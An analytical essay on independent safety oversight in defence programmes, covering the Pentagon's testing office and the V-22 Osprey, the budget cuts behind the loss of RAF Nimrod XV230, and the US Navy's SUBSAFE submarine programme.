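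Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The president appoints the director, a civilian, with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for any dismissal. Since 1994 the U.S. Code has let the director take concerns to the defence secretary without anyone else's approval.

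The office's influence comes mainly from a legal condition on production. Under the U.S. Code in 2000, a major weapon could not go beyond low-rate production "until initial operational test and evaluation of the program is completed". The director then had to analyse the results and report to the secretary and Congress before the Pentagon could make its final decision.

The law required the military to complete the evaluation, but the weapon did not have to pass. The Pentagon could still buy an aircraft that the director had reported was dangerous. The requirement also did not prevent low-rate production, which had begun in 1997. The director's main authority was over operational tests, while the Osprey's managers had cut developmental tests, which engineers use to learn how a design behaves. The operational evaluation eventually exposed the hazard while troops were on board.

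On 17 November 2000 the director, Philip Coyle, reported that a pilot who exceeded the Osprey's limits might get no recognisable warning before an uncontrollable roll. He asked for more descent tests and trials of several heavily loaded Ospreys flying close together. He also criticised the Osprey's reliability, which was worse than that of the CH-46, the 1960s helicopter it was meant to replace.

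On 11 December another Osprey crashed in North Carolina, killing four Marines. This time the cause was a failed hydraulic line and a software flaw that made the aircraft harder to control each time the pilots reset the flight controls. Nobody had noticed the flaw in laboratories or in flight for more than four years, and descent tests would not have revealed it. Four days after the crash, Defence Secretary William Cohen set up the review panel, and the decision on full-rate production was postponed until the panel reported its findings.

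How much Coyle's report contributed to the delay is unclear. According to the panel's history of the programme, the Navy's acquisition chief had already postponed the decision over reliability problems in the evaluation. Its introduction says the Marine Corps asked for a delay because of both those problems and the December crash. GAO credited its own findings for the delay. The requirement for a formal decision probably helped all the critics, because officials had to make it with the evidence against the aircraft in front of them.

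The panel recommended keeping the Osprey but building it at the lowest practical rate while engineers fixed it. The programme office had planned to build about 66 aircraft between 2001 and the end of follow-up testing in 2004. The Pentagon's regular budgets for those four years paid for 40, so fewer aircraft needed expensive changes later.

NAVAIR resumed the descent tests after the Osprey returned to flight in 2002. Pilots found that they could escape vortex ring state by tilting the rotors forward for a couple of seconds, if they had enough altitude. NAVAIR kept the descent limit of 800 feet per minute and added a cockpit warning. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in September 2005, nearly five years late, and the Marines first took the aircraft to war in 2007.

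### Cuts to the testing office since 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Like the cuts that preceded the loss of the RAF's Nimrod XV230, this one reduced an organisation rather than particular tests. Hegseth wrote in the order that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, as quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported an expected saving of $300 million a year. For comparison, the Navy estimated in 1999 that the Osprey programme alone would cost $38.1 billion.

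GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Before the order, the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order reduced that to 30. GAO's breakdown by department adds up to 45 posts in January 2026, which suggests a partial recovery, but it starts from 89 posts instead of 126, so the counts may not be comparable.

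The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had ended or merged, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes to oversee, sometimes in fields they did not know well. The order also stopped work by an outside research institute that managed the office's test data, and staff lost access to the data for about two months.

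The staff worried that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026).

GAO's evidence about the effects comes largely from the office's own employees, who have an interest in a bigger office. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and it did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a defect because of the cuts. But the staff mainly worried about shortfalls that nobody would record, which would be hard to find this soon.

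*10 USC 139* requires the director to have "sufficient professional staff" but sets no number. In December 2025 Congress also required the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats and critics of the cuts, wrote to Hegseth on 12 August 2026 that the Pentagon had still supplied no analysis to justify them. GAO reported in June that the office, which had lost most of its staff a year earlier, was studying its own workload.

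The office has also become less open. On 30 July 2026 it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this was to strengthen "operational security", according to POGO, a campaign group that has republished the reports. Anyone who knew the addresses could still find the files on the Pentagon's site in mid-August. The director can still report to Congress in private but cannot veto a weapon, so public criticism is one of the office's few ways to influence a decision.

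DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) appeared in March, after the legal deadline of 31 January. Carroll Quade signed it as acting director. Hegseth had appointed Quade from the post of deputy for test and evaluation at the Navy, one of the services whose weapons the office judges.

### Repairs that the Osprey still needs

The Osprey's managers have also postponed repairs to aircraft already in service. In November 2023 an Osprey crashed off Japan after a gearbox failure, killing eight people. Investigators found that the programme office had not passed on the findings of earlier risk assessments of the gearbox. In *Osprey Aircraft*, Moldafsky (2026) told Congress on behalf of GAO that 28 known risks specific to the Osprey remained unresolved in June 2025, with a median age of about nine years. Officials gave several reasons, including difficult engineering and "shifting funding priorities".

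NAVAIR's own review, published in December 2025, also found that delayed fixes had allowed risks to accumulate. It still judged the aircraft safe to fly under existing controls, according to the Marine Corps' *NAVAIR Releases V-22 Comprehensive Review Findings* (2025). The Southern Maryland Chronicle's *NAVAIR affirms Osprey safety* (2025) reports that NAVAIR aims to finish fitting gearboxes with gears made from purer steel by 2033 and to replace another part of the drive system by 2034. Some crews will fly with the older parts until then.

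## Budget cuts and the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230

Britain's Ministry of Defence made cuts that were harder to count than those of the Osprey's managers, who had deleted tests from a written plan. From 2000 the ministry pressed the organisation that supported its aircraft to cut costs by a fifth, and in the same years the RAF lost many of the people and routines that had checked whether its aircraft were safe. On 2 September 2006 the Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died, the largest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War.

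In December 2007 the defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to look into the wider causes. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) criticised ten people by name, two of them former heads of military logistics. The inquiry had no statutory powers, worked in ministry offices and borrowed some of its staff from the ministry. Even so, Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought its conclusions and naming of individuals put its independence beyond doubt.

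### Three design changes and a fire

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft developed from the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in October 1969. On its last flight, it refuelled from a tanker aircraft and turned towards its patrol area. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* (2016), the crew reported fire and smoke warnings 11 minutes after refuelling. Within another minute, the fire breached the pressure hull. The crew declared an emergency and turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded before they could land.

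The fire began in a compartment beside the No. 7 fuel tank, near the root of the right wing. Engineers called it a dry bay because it was not supposed to contain fuel. It had no fire detector or extinguisher, and according to *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), the crew could not reach it.

Three changes to the design had brought fuel and heat together there. In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried very hot air from running engines to start the others. In about 1979 its successor, British Aerospace, connected an extra cooling pack to the duct. A post in the pilots' forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* explained that the duct had to stay full of hot air whenever the pack was running, so the fuel system was next to a hot pipe for much longer. In about 1989 British Aerospace fitted permanent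 equipment for refuelling in flight, and a tank could then overflow and spill fuel during refuelling.

Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot pipework ignited the fuel, most probably at the insulation on the cooling pack's section. The source of the fuel was less certain. The most likely was an overflow during refuelling, followed by a leaking pipe coupling. Investigators left the crash site early because enemy forces were nearby, and most of the wreckage then disappeared. BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, said the cause "will never finally be determined", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But British and American accident investigators confirmed the military inquiry's main conclusions, and fuel from either source would have reached the same hot pipe.

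AIN (2008) reported that after the crash the RAF suspended air-to-air refuelling of its Nimrods and stopped using some of their hot-air systems. It could have taken both steps earlier if anyone had recognised the hazard. In November 2004, a duct connected to the cooling pack had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, and Haddon-Cave thought this rupture should have been a "wake up call".

### The warning of 1998

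The RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety, a small independent directorate, began reviewing the Nimrod fleet in 1997. The aircraft were nearly 30 years old, and the RAF planned to keep the patrol version until 2006. In July 1998 the inspectors reported that crews and engineers were coping with too few people, declining experience and fewer working aircraft. They described a conflict between "ever-reducing resources" and steady or rising demands, and asked for managers who would watch closely for any threat to safety.

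At a meeting that September, officials dismissed the concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". The report did rely heavily on what people at the Nimrod's base, RAF Kinloss in Scotland, had told the inspectors. It did not mention the hot duct, and nobody could have used it to find the fault. But the people at Kinloss were the ones trying to maintain old aircraft with fewer staff, and many of them had the same complaints when Haddon-Cave visited ten years later.

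### A 20% savings target

A government defence review in 1998 led the ministry to merge the army, navy and RAF support branches into one Defence Logistics Organisation, which opened in April 2000 with 43,000 staff (Haddon-Cave, 2009, chapter 13, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*). Its purpose was sensible, since three separate storage and supply systems duplicated a great deal of work.

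General Sam Cowan, the first head of the new organisation, committed it to cutting its "output costs", the full cost of the support it delivered, by 20%, or £1.863 billion, in about five years. The ministry was already cutting the defence budget by 3% over three years and assuming efficiency gains of 3% a year for four years. The ministry deducted expected savings at the start of each financial year, so a unit that failed to make them ran short of money.

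When asked where the 20% came from, Cowan replied, "It comes entirely from me." The figure could have been 15% or 25%. Cowan had not tested whether it was realistic or assessed its overall risk, reasoning that staff would assess each saving when they proposed it.

By mid-2002 the organisation had more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives. Even if staff had assessed every one properly, they would have assumed each time that the rest of the organisation was working normally. Regular audits can make up for having fewer engineers on a project team, and vice versa, but the savings programme put pressure on both at once, which made it a possible common cause of failure.

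After incidents at the Dounreay nuclear site in 1999, regulators required civil nuclear operators to check how any reorganisation or cut in resources might affect safety. The Ministry of Defence adopted a similar rule in 2006.

Air Chief Marshal Malcolm Pledger succeeded Cowan in September 2002, when the organisation had achieved only 5.6 of the 20 percentage points. Pledger sped up the programme with a new plan that required every project team to cut the cost of owning its equipment by 10% by March 2004 and by another 10% a year later. The management consultancy McKinsey recommended reducing staff by 20% to 40%, and the ministry agreed. The organisation's 2003 business plan listed 12 main risks, none of them about safety.

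Meanwhile the Nimrods had more to do, because British forces were fighting in Afghanistan and, from March 2003, in Iraq. The ministry had expected a replacement aircraft in 2005, but in February 2003 it postponed the date to 2009. In its safety report for 2003, the logistics organisation stated that cuts had not compromised airworthiness, meaning an aircraft's fitness to fly safely. It also acknowledged that a lack of money had prevented some modifications intended to improve airworthiness.

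### What the RAF lost

In the 1990s the Chief Engineer RAF, usually an air marshal, was responsible for the airworthiness of every RAF aircraft. The chief engineer's full-time audit team visited the groups that managed each type of aircraft. The chief engineer also chaired regular Support Authority Reviews, at which the officers in charge of an aircraft had to justify its safety and answer questions. Cowan called these meetings "grand theatre". A former engineering policy officer told Haddon-Cave that anyone who didn't know exactly what was happening in their fleet "would get skinned alive".

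Haddon-Cave listed ten ways in which the ministry weakened this system. Six involved removing or breaking up something specific.

| What the RAF lost | When | What it had done |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Engineer RAF | 2000 | Took overall responsibility for airworthiness |
| Support Authority Reviews and most full airworthiness audits | From 2000 | Made officers defend the safety of their aircraft |
| Inspectorate of Flight Safety | 2002 | Inspected RAF stations and reviewed aircraft |
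| Technical support dedicated to aircraft | 2004 | Helped project teams find patterns in defects |
| Strike Command's Role Office | About 2005 | Analysed incidents and audited stations |
| Two-star officer's place in the chain of responsibility | April 2005 | Supervised the airworthiness work of project leaders |

The other four were more gradual. The officers who chaired the main airworthiness committee became more junior, and in 2004 its members discussed abolishing it. Engineers lost senior posts to people with business skills. Officials tried to merge the RAF's engineering policy post into a general office. They also came to treat airworthiness as another branch of health and safety, alongside fire and the environment.

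Few of these changes looked reckless at the time. For example, the ministry replaced the Inspectorate of Flight Safety with a joint centre for all three services, which was reasonable because the services increasingly operated together. But the new centre could audit only down to command headquarters, while the old inspectors had flown with crews and talked to staff of every rank. The RAF then cut its own flight safety staff, apparently believing that the centre would do the inspectorate's work.

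Haddon-Cave conceded that the cuts' individual effects were hard to identify, but the removal of the two-star officer in April 2005 cannot explain the errors in the Nimrod's safety case, which was complete by early that year. The loss of the Support Authority Reviews is a more plausible explanation, because they had lapsed before work on the safety case began. Reviewers had missed the hot duct throughout the 1990s, but by 2004 someone had logged the hazard as unresolved, so a reviewer would only have had to ask about the unresolved entries to find it.

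### The safety case of 2001 to 2005

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some AI labs publish risk reports with a similar purpose. The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems had started work on the Nimrod's safety case the year before.

BAE was to identify and assess the hazards. BAE's customer, the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, was the ministry group responsible for the aircraft and would then deal with any hazards that remained. QinetiQ, a defence technology company that had once been part of the ministry, acted as independent adviser.

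The work failed at each stage, according to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and both included Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the cross-feed duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives gave the impression that the job was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

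The project team accepted the work without reading BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The team then went through the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable". Group Captain George Baber, who led the team, later told the inquest that someone had made a mistake in the hazard assessment. According to a BBC report copied into the same pilots' forum thread, he said they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew now.

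Haddon-Cave's explanation was that nearly everyone involved believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who are already sure an aircraft is safe tend to treat its safety case as paperwork and an open hazard as an entry still to be filled in. The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft had carried the permanent refuelling equipment for at most about 15 of those years and had flown much less before the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

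Auditors who visited the project team in February 2004 described its safety management system as "comprehensive and robust (albeit probably expensive)". In another audit in September 2005, auditors praised the team for managing the data in its hazard log well. That log recorded the hazards in the safety case, including the one the team had rated wrongly. The auditors were checking whether the team had procedures and followed them, and it did.

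Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little empirical evidence on the benefits of safety cases in general. They also noted the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that safety cases can do harm even if cost is ignored. The loss of the Nimrod partly supports her concern, because a signed safety case could reassure people who might otherwise have kept asking questions. But the Nimrod's safety case also put hazard H73 on a list, which decades of ordinary maintenance had not done. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them inside the ministry and renaming them "Risk Cases".

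### How the savings affected the project team

Baber's job was to keep the aircraft flying, support two wars, deliver savings and reorganise maintenance. Baber was also the team's project engineer, responsible for technical standards, so the same person had to meet the budget and decide whether meeting it was safe. The US Navy's submarine programme gives those jobs to separate people. The ministry let qualified project leaders choose whether to combine them, and combining them was common.

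The letter that delegated airworthiness authority to Baber in November 2003 put great emphasis on the cost-saving programme and dealt with airworthiness in the last of its 31 paragraphs. Baber's deputy for the aircraft, Wing Commander Michael Eagles, was busy negotiating support contracts with industry. The safety case was left to the team's safety manager, Frank Walsh, a relatively junior official with little supervision. Baber's line managers between 2002 and early 2005 were a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, none of whom could easily judge the engineering.

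These pressures explain the project team's inattention better than they explain the poor work at BAE and QinetiQ. Neither company had to meet the logistics organisation's savings target, and QinetiQ could have read the reports with very little effort. The savings made the ministry less likely to catch the contractors' mistakes. Haddon-Cave called the organisational failures a significant cause of the loss, which seems right. But he also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss, whatever else was happening in the ministry.

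### Disputes over the blame

Cowan told the review that the 20% was an "aspirational target", that any savings would come from working differently, and that nobody had passed an arbitrary cut down to the Nimrod team. Haddon-Cave called this naive, if not disingenuous, because the staff who had to find the money treated the target as an order. Cowan has a point about the early years, since the chapter does not identify any sum taken from the Nimrod's safety work. The defence is much weaker after 2002, when Pledger's plan gave every project team its own percentage to cut.

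Pledger had not chosen the target and described it as "my arrival present, sitting there ticking". A helicopter pilot by background, he admitted that he was not fully qualified for the job and had "no idea" whether the savings were achievable. But he said that an officer who had accepted a posting had to "salute smartly and get on with it". Haddon-Cave accepted that Pledger had inherited a bad situation but thought a new chief should at least have questioned the pace, because the programme was already behind and a war was approaching. That view is fair, though the ministry had also created a system in which its most senior logistics officer felt unable to object.

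Baber said there was sometimes a "lack of supervision" and that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the two-star officer. Haddon-Cave agreed that supervision was inadequate, but he blamed the structure more than he blamed Baber's superiors, who had seen clean audits and considered him capable. He also held Baber, Eagles and Walsh responsible for their own mistakes.

*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* disputes when the decline began, tracing it to an RAF supply policy written in 1987 and issued in January 1988. It argues that internal audits reported the damage throughout the 1990s, under the chief engineers whom Haddon-Cave praised, and that he ignored this evidence. It also partly defends Baber, arguing that he should have inherited an up-to-date safety case but instead had to commission one.

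The critics do not quote the policy, so it is hard to judge how much harm it did. But Haddon-Cave's chapter supports dating the start of the decline before 1998. The inspectors who complained of shrinking resources in July 1998 had started work in 1997, before the savings programme began. The ministry had been making cuts since the end of the Cold War, and the RAF's flight safety staff had been shrinking since 1996. All three design flaws were in place by about 1989. The 20% target probably accelerated a decline that had already begun, and the chief engineers' system of the 1990s was less reliable than Haddon-Cave suggested.

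### The Military Aviation Authority

Haddon-Cave recommended an independent regulator for military aircraft, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in 2010. A working group formed in 1999 had already proposed a single Defence Safety Authority, but its members could not agree on how to organise it. In December 2005, nine months before the crash, a ministry study concluded that a stand-alone aviation authority "was not required" and suggested a "virtual" one made up of existing offices. The ministry eventually created the Defence Safety Authority in April 2015, according to the authority's *Annual Assurance Report* (2018), and the MAA is now part of it.

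The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) has been willing to report bad news. Its director wrote in the *Defence Air Safety Annual Report* for the period to March 2015 that he could give only limited assurance of air safety across defence, much as in the previous assessment. The MAA has also published a report by an external audit panel, and its safety case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod to teach engineers about common mistakes.

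The Ministry of Defence's current rules, in *JSP 815 Annex H* (2026), require three levels of safety checks. The people doing the work check it first, those who oversee them check it separately, and people "totally independent" of the part of defence concerned carry out the third check. This is a better arrangement than the Nimrod team had, provided the third group examines the engineering as well as the paperwork.

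The regulator's independence is debatable. In its *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (August 2026), the Defence Safety Authority says it acts with "operational independence" and can investigate accidents and enforce its rules. But it works under a charter from the defence secretary, who is also responsible for the forces it regulates, and a later secretary could presumably change the charter. The Pentagon's testing director has a firmer legal basis, though that did not prevent the staff cuts of 2025.

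The forces the authority oversees may soon face another round of cuts. Halldale's *Defence Debacle in the UK* reports that a funding shortfall will probably force the ministry to reduce day-to-day spending, and that much of the reduction is likely to fall on training, exercises and readiness.

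## The US Navy's submarine safety programme

SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, began in 1963, and the Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine at sea. Unlike the Nimrod project team, SUBSAFE separates the people who must meet a budget from the people who decide whether a cheaper or faster option is safe. Its auditors missed a long-running fraud, and the Navy is now under heavy pressure to build submarines faster.

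### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians.

The Navy never established the exact cause. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. The spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the pipes.

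Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the work did not delay the vessel. They found that 14% were substandard. If the sample was typical, more than 400 of the submarine's joints were substandard, and even a cautious estimate is about 250. Despite this clear warning, the Navy let Thresher sail without testing the rest.

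Investigators also found that records of the work on the submarine were missing or incomplete, according to the SUBSAFE chapter of Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. The Navy set up SUBSAFE within two months and issued its requirements that December.

### The record before and after

Sullivan counted 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years, while Leveson counted 15. Since 1963 the Navy has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and had no SUBSAFE certificate.

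Scorpion had been due for a major overhaul in 1967. The Navy wanted its submarines at sea during the Cold War, so the Chief of Naval Operations, its most senior officer, allowed a shorter overhaul and postponed the SUBSAFE inspections. Scorpion also went without the improved emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks. But Leveson thinks one of Scorpion's own torpedoes most likely exploded and sank it, and Sullivan testified that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. The case is therefore good evidence that the Navy would set its new rules aside when it was in a hurry, but it doesn't show that following them would have saved the crew.

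The usual comparison of 16 losses with none also overstates what SUBSAFE achieved, though the record still favours the programme. At least five of the earlier submarines sank after collisions, which SUBSAFE was not meant to prevent. Between the end of the Second World War and SUBSAFE's creation, the Navy lost three submarines: one to a battery explosion and fire, one to a collision, and only Thresher to the kind of failure SUBSAFE addresses. At a rate of one such loss in about 18 years, the Navy could have expected three or four more by 2026, with about a 3% chance of none. However, a rate estimated from a single loss is very uncertain, and submarines have also improved in other ways.

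An accident in January 2005 provides more direct evidence. USS San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain, which killed one sailor and wrecked the bow. The crew needed the equipment that SUBSAFE covers, and it worked. The pressure hull held, the emergency blow system operated and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

### A narrow scope and written evidence

SUBSAFE aims to keep water out of the submarine and to ensure that the crew can control flooding and surface if water gets in. Its rules apply only to the structures and systems that engineers identify as important to those aims. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy scrapped USS Miami after an arsonist set fire to it in a shipyard in 2012, but the loss did not count against SUBSAFE. Leveson argues that this narrow scope makes the extra rigour practical, because the Navy does not have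 to pay for it everywhere.

Within the boundary, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", a statement of fact about a part's quality, based on observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. For a weld, this would include records of the metal, the welder's qualification for that procedure and the inspection of the finished joint. The people responsible sign for their work. Without this evidence, the Navy has no basis for certifying the part, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it.

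This rule can be wasteful. A shipyard might have to redo a sound weld because someone lost the paperwork. But the rule excludes the reasoning that misled the Nimrod's engineers, who took 30 years of flying as proof of safety. SUBSAFE also does not accept a calculated probability of failure in place of evidence, because such probabilities are usually impossible to verify.

A new or overhauled submarine must be certified before its sea trials, and the Navy reviews it again before allowing it to operate without restriction. Anyone who later opens up a certified system must document the work and show that the system is back in its certified condition. After the Thresher disaster, the Navy limited each submarine's depth and manoeuvres until it was recertified. An official who was unsure about a submarine could therefore limit its depth instead of holding it in port, and a partial restriction is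 easier to impose than a complete stop.

Auditors examine individual submarines and the organisations that work on them. A typical team has 20 to 30 people, about four-fifths of them from other SUBSAFE sites, so most auditors do work similar to the work they audit. They inspect a sample of the installed equipment as well as the records.

Before 1986, SUBSAFE auditors checked only submarines, not shipyards or headquarters. Reviews in the mid-1980s, which gained urgency after the space shuttle Challenger exploded, found complacency "fostered by past success" and staff who had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. By then, SUBSAFE had gone more than 20 years without losing a certified submarine. The Navy then extended the audits to every level, including its own headquarters.

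### Who can approve a departure

Three offices at Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains the Navy's ships, share power over SUBSAFE decisions.

| Office | Main job | Power over a substandard part |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Deliver submarines on time and within budget | Can ask for a waiver but cannot grant it |
| Technical authority | Set engineering requirements | Grants or refuses the waiver |
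| Safety office | Run SUBSAFE and audit compliance | Can challenge the other two and stop certification |

Suppose two weeks before a submarine's sea trials, an inspector finds that a seawater valve is slightly thinner than the drawing requires. Replacing it would take three months. The programme manager, who would have to explain the delay, asks for a waiver to keep the valve.

The request goes to an engineer who holds a warrant, or formal authority, for that type of equipment. The engineer works out how the missing metal affects the valve's strength at full depth and discusses the risk with the programme manager and the safety office. If the valve is still strong enough, the engineer may grant the waiver. If not, the manager can choose only among options the technical authority accepts, such as an approved repair or a new valve. The manager can argue, but NAVSEA's engineering directorate,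 which Sullivan represented in 2003, makes the final decision on technical requirements.

The manager cannot get around a refusal by leaving the valve out of the paperwork, unless the other two offices also miss it. To get certification, the manager must present the evidence to a senior officer with representatives of the technical authority and the safety office in the room. Both must agree, and any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved. The senior officer must also make sure they have discussed and resolved any dissent.

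In the Navy's programme, the decision on a waiver belongs to an engineer who does not have to meet the delivery date, rather than to the manager who does. By contrast, the Pentagon's test office cannot block a weapon, and the UK Ministry of Defence abolished the RAF's chief engineer post in 2000.

The separation between the three offices has limits. All three belong to the Navy, and in 2003 the safety office sat within the directorate whose head certified overhauled submarines. The safety office became independent only in 1985, so its independence cannot explain the first 22 years of SUBSAFE's record. Leveson adds that the arrangement works only if top managers support it when a programme manager complains. In Scorpion's case, the Navy's most senior officer had approved the shortcut.

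### The Columbia board's comparison with NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. NASA had begun studying the Navy's submarine programme in August 2002, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the two organisations.

The board found that SUBSAFE's requirements were clear and achievable and that the Navy rarely waived them. NASA's requirements were also clear, but easier to waive. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, for just over 4,000 critical components.

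The board traced much of the difference to who controlled the engineers and the money. At NASA, the shuttle programme controlled both engineering and safety, and it bought safety services from the agency's space centres. Its budget determined how much it could buy, and the safety staff's jobs depended on the programme they were checking. One official at the Johnson Space Center had safety roles for the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of work they had also directed.

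NASA had known about the conflict of interest for years. In 1990 the General Accounting Office recommended paying for the safety offices centrally, but NASA never did. In 2000 the agency proposed safety upgrades for the shuttle, then rejected or postponed nearly all of them, largely because of cost. It also cut mandatory inspection points by more than half as it handed more work to a contractor.

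The comparison is somewhat unfair to NASA. Dulac and colleagues point out that the shuttle used technology that nobody fully understood, and that NASA could not have flown it without leaving some uncertainties unresolved. Some of the waivers were therefore probably unavoidable. But uncertain technology does not explain why the safety staff relied on the programme for money, and it makes an independent opinion more valuable. The board concluded that an independent technical authority should control safety requirements and any waivers.

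The board also described SUBSAFE as "relatively immune to budget pressures". Sullivan was less confident when he testified two months later. NAVSEA had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998, but departures left a net gain of only 300. With further staff cuts under way, he worried about the command's ability to support and oversee submarine work. Separate offices can protect engineers from a programme manager but not from cuts to the whole command.

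### Thirty-two years of false steel tests

SUBSAFE's auditors relied on documents, some of which were false. Over 32 years, Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for steel castings that shipbuilders used in submarine hulls. She did this for more than 240 batches, about half of what the foundry produced for the Navy, and the steel went into 30 submarines, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022).

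The fraud came to light in May 2017, when another laboratory employee noticed altered test cards. The foundry's owner, Bradken, told the Navy about the discrepancies but then suggested that they were not the result of fraud, which slowed the Navy's investigation. Bradken paid $10.9 million to settle the government's claims (Department of Justice, *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations*, 2020). Thomas pleaded guilty and received a 30-month prison sentence.

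An auditor who asked for a bad casting's test record would have found a complete, signed one. The Boston tunnel's managers had similarly accepted epoxy based on the manufacturer's certificates. The false results were also a common cause of failure, since one person's dishonesty affected 30 submarines with different crews and inspectors.

Retesting the metal would have been a much better check. Thomas had falsified results for about half of the castings, so a random sample of five would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one with falsified results. An outside laboratory would then have had a good chance of exposing the fraud if it repeated the tests the steel had failed.

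None of the 30 submarines sank, but their hulls may never have needed the missing strength. The Navy requires tough steel partly so that a hull can survive a collision, and few submarines collide with anything. The fraud was well under way when Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had never lost a certified submarine. After the fraud was discovered, the Navy spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 hours of engineering work assessing the risk, and it still has to monitor some of the parts.

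The judge called the fraud "a crime of pride and ego" and thought Thomas believed she knew better than the people who set the standards. The fraud was therefore not a case of cost cutting, but it had a similar effect, because Thomas decided that the submarines could do without a safety margin she had no authority to reduce.

### Cost and delay

SUBSAFE involves about 40,000 people, many of them private contractors. The programme's strictness can create pressure to ignore it. In the 1960s, its quality requirements made seawater piping and other critical parts scarce. These shortages made overhauls harder to finish on time and may have contributed to the decision to shorten the USS Scorpion's overhaul.

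The Navy has unusual reasons to accept the expense of SUBSAFE. It employs the crews, and its senior managers and designers often go to sea on a submarine's first trials. Everyone at headquarters who works on SUBSAFE attends annual training, which includes listening to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Delays are expensive, but the Navy does not lose customers to a faster rival.

Leveson thinks that most of SUBSAFE's methods could work in private industry and notes that the Navy's contractors already follow them. Those contractors, however, have a customer that insists on the rules and pays for them. Dulac and colleagues argue that most organisations exist to do something other than stay safe, and that they will sometimes put other goals ahead of safety unless safeguards prevent it. A company could copy the three offices quite easily, but it would struggle more to accept the delays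 when a competitor was about to release a similar product.

### Production pressure since 2025

Delays in building and maintaining submarines are now straining the Navy's own patience. In August 2025 its shipbuilders were delivering about 1.3 Virginia-class attack submarines a year, but it needs 2.3 to meet its commitments, including sales to Australia. *Pentagon Wants 3-Star Sub Czar to Lead All New Construction Programs* (LaGrone, 2025) reported that the first of the new Columbia-class missile submarines was up to two years late. Maintenance is also slow. According to *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds* (Peck, 2026), supporting idle submarines and their crews cost $3.4 billion, though the delays have many causes and the article does not blame SUBSAFE.

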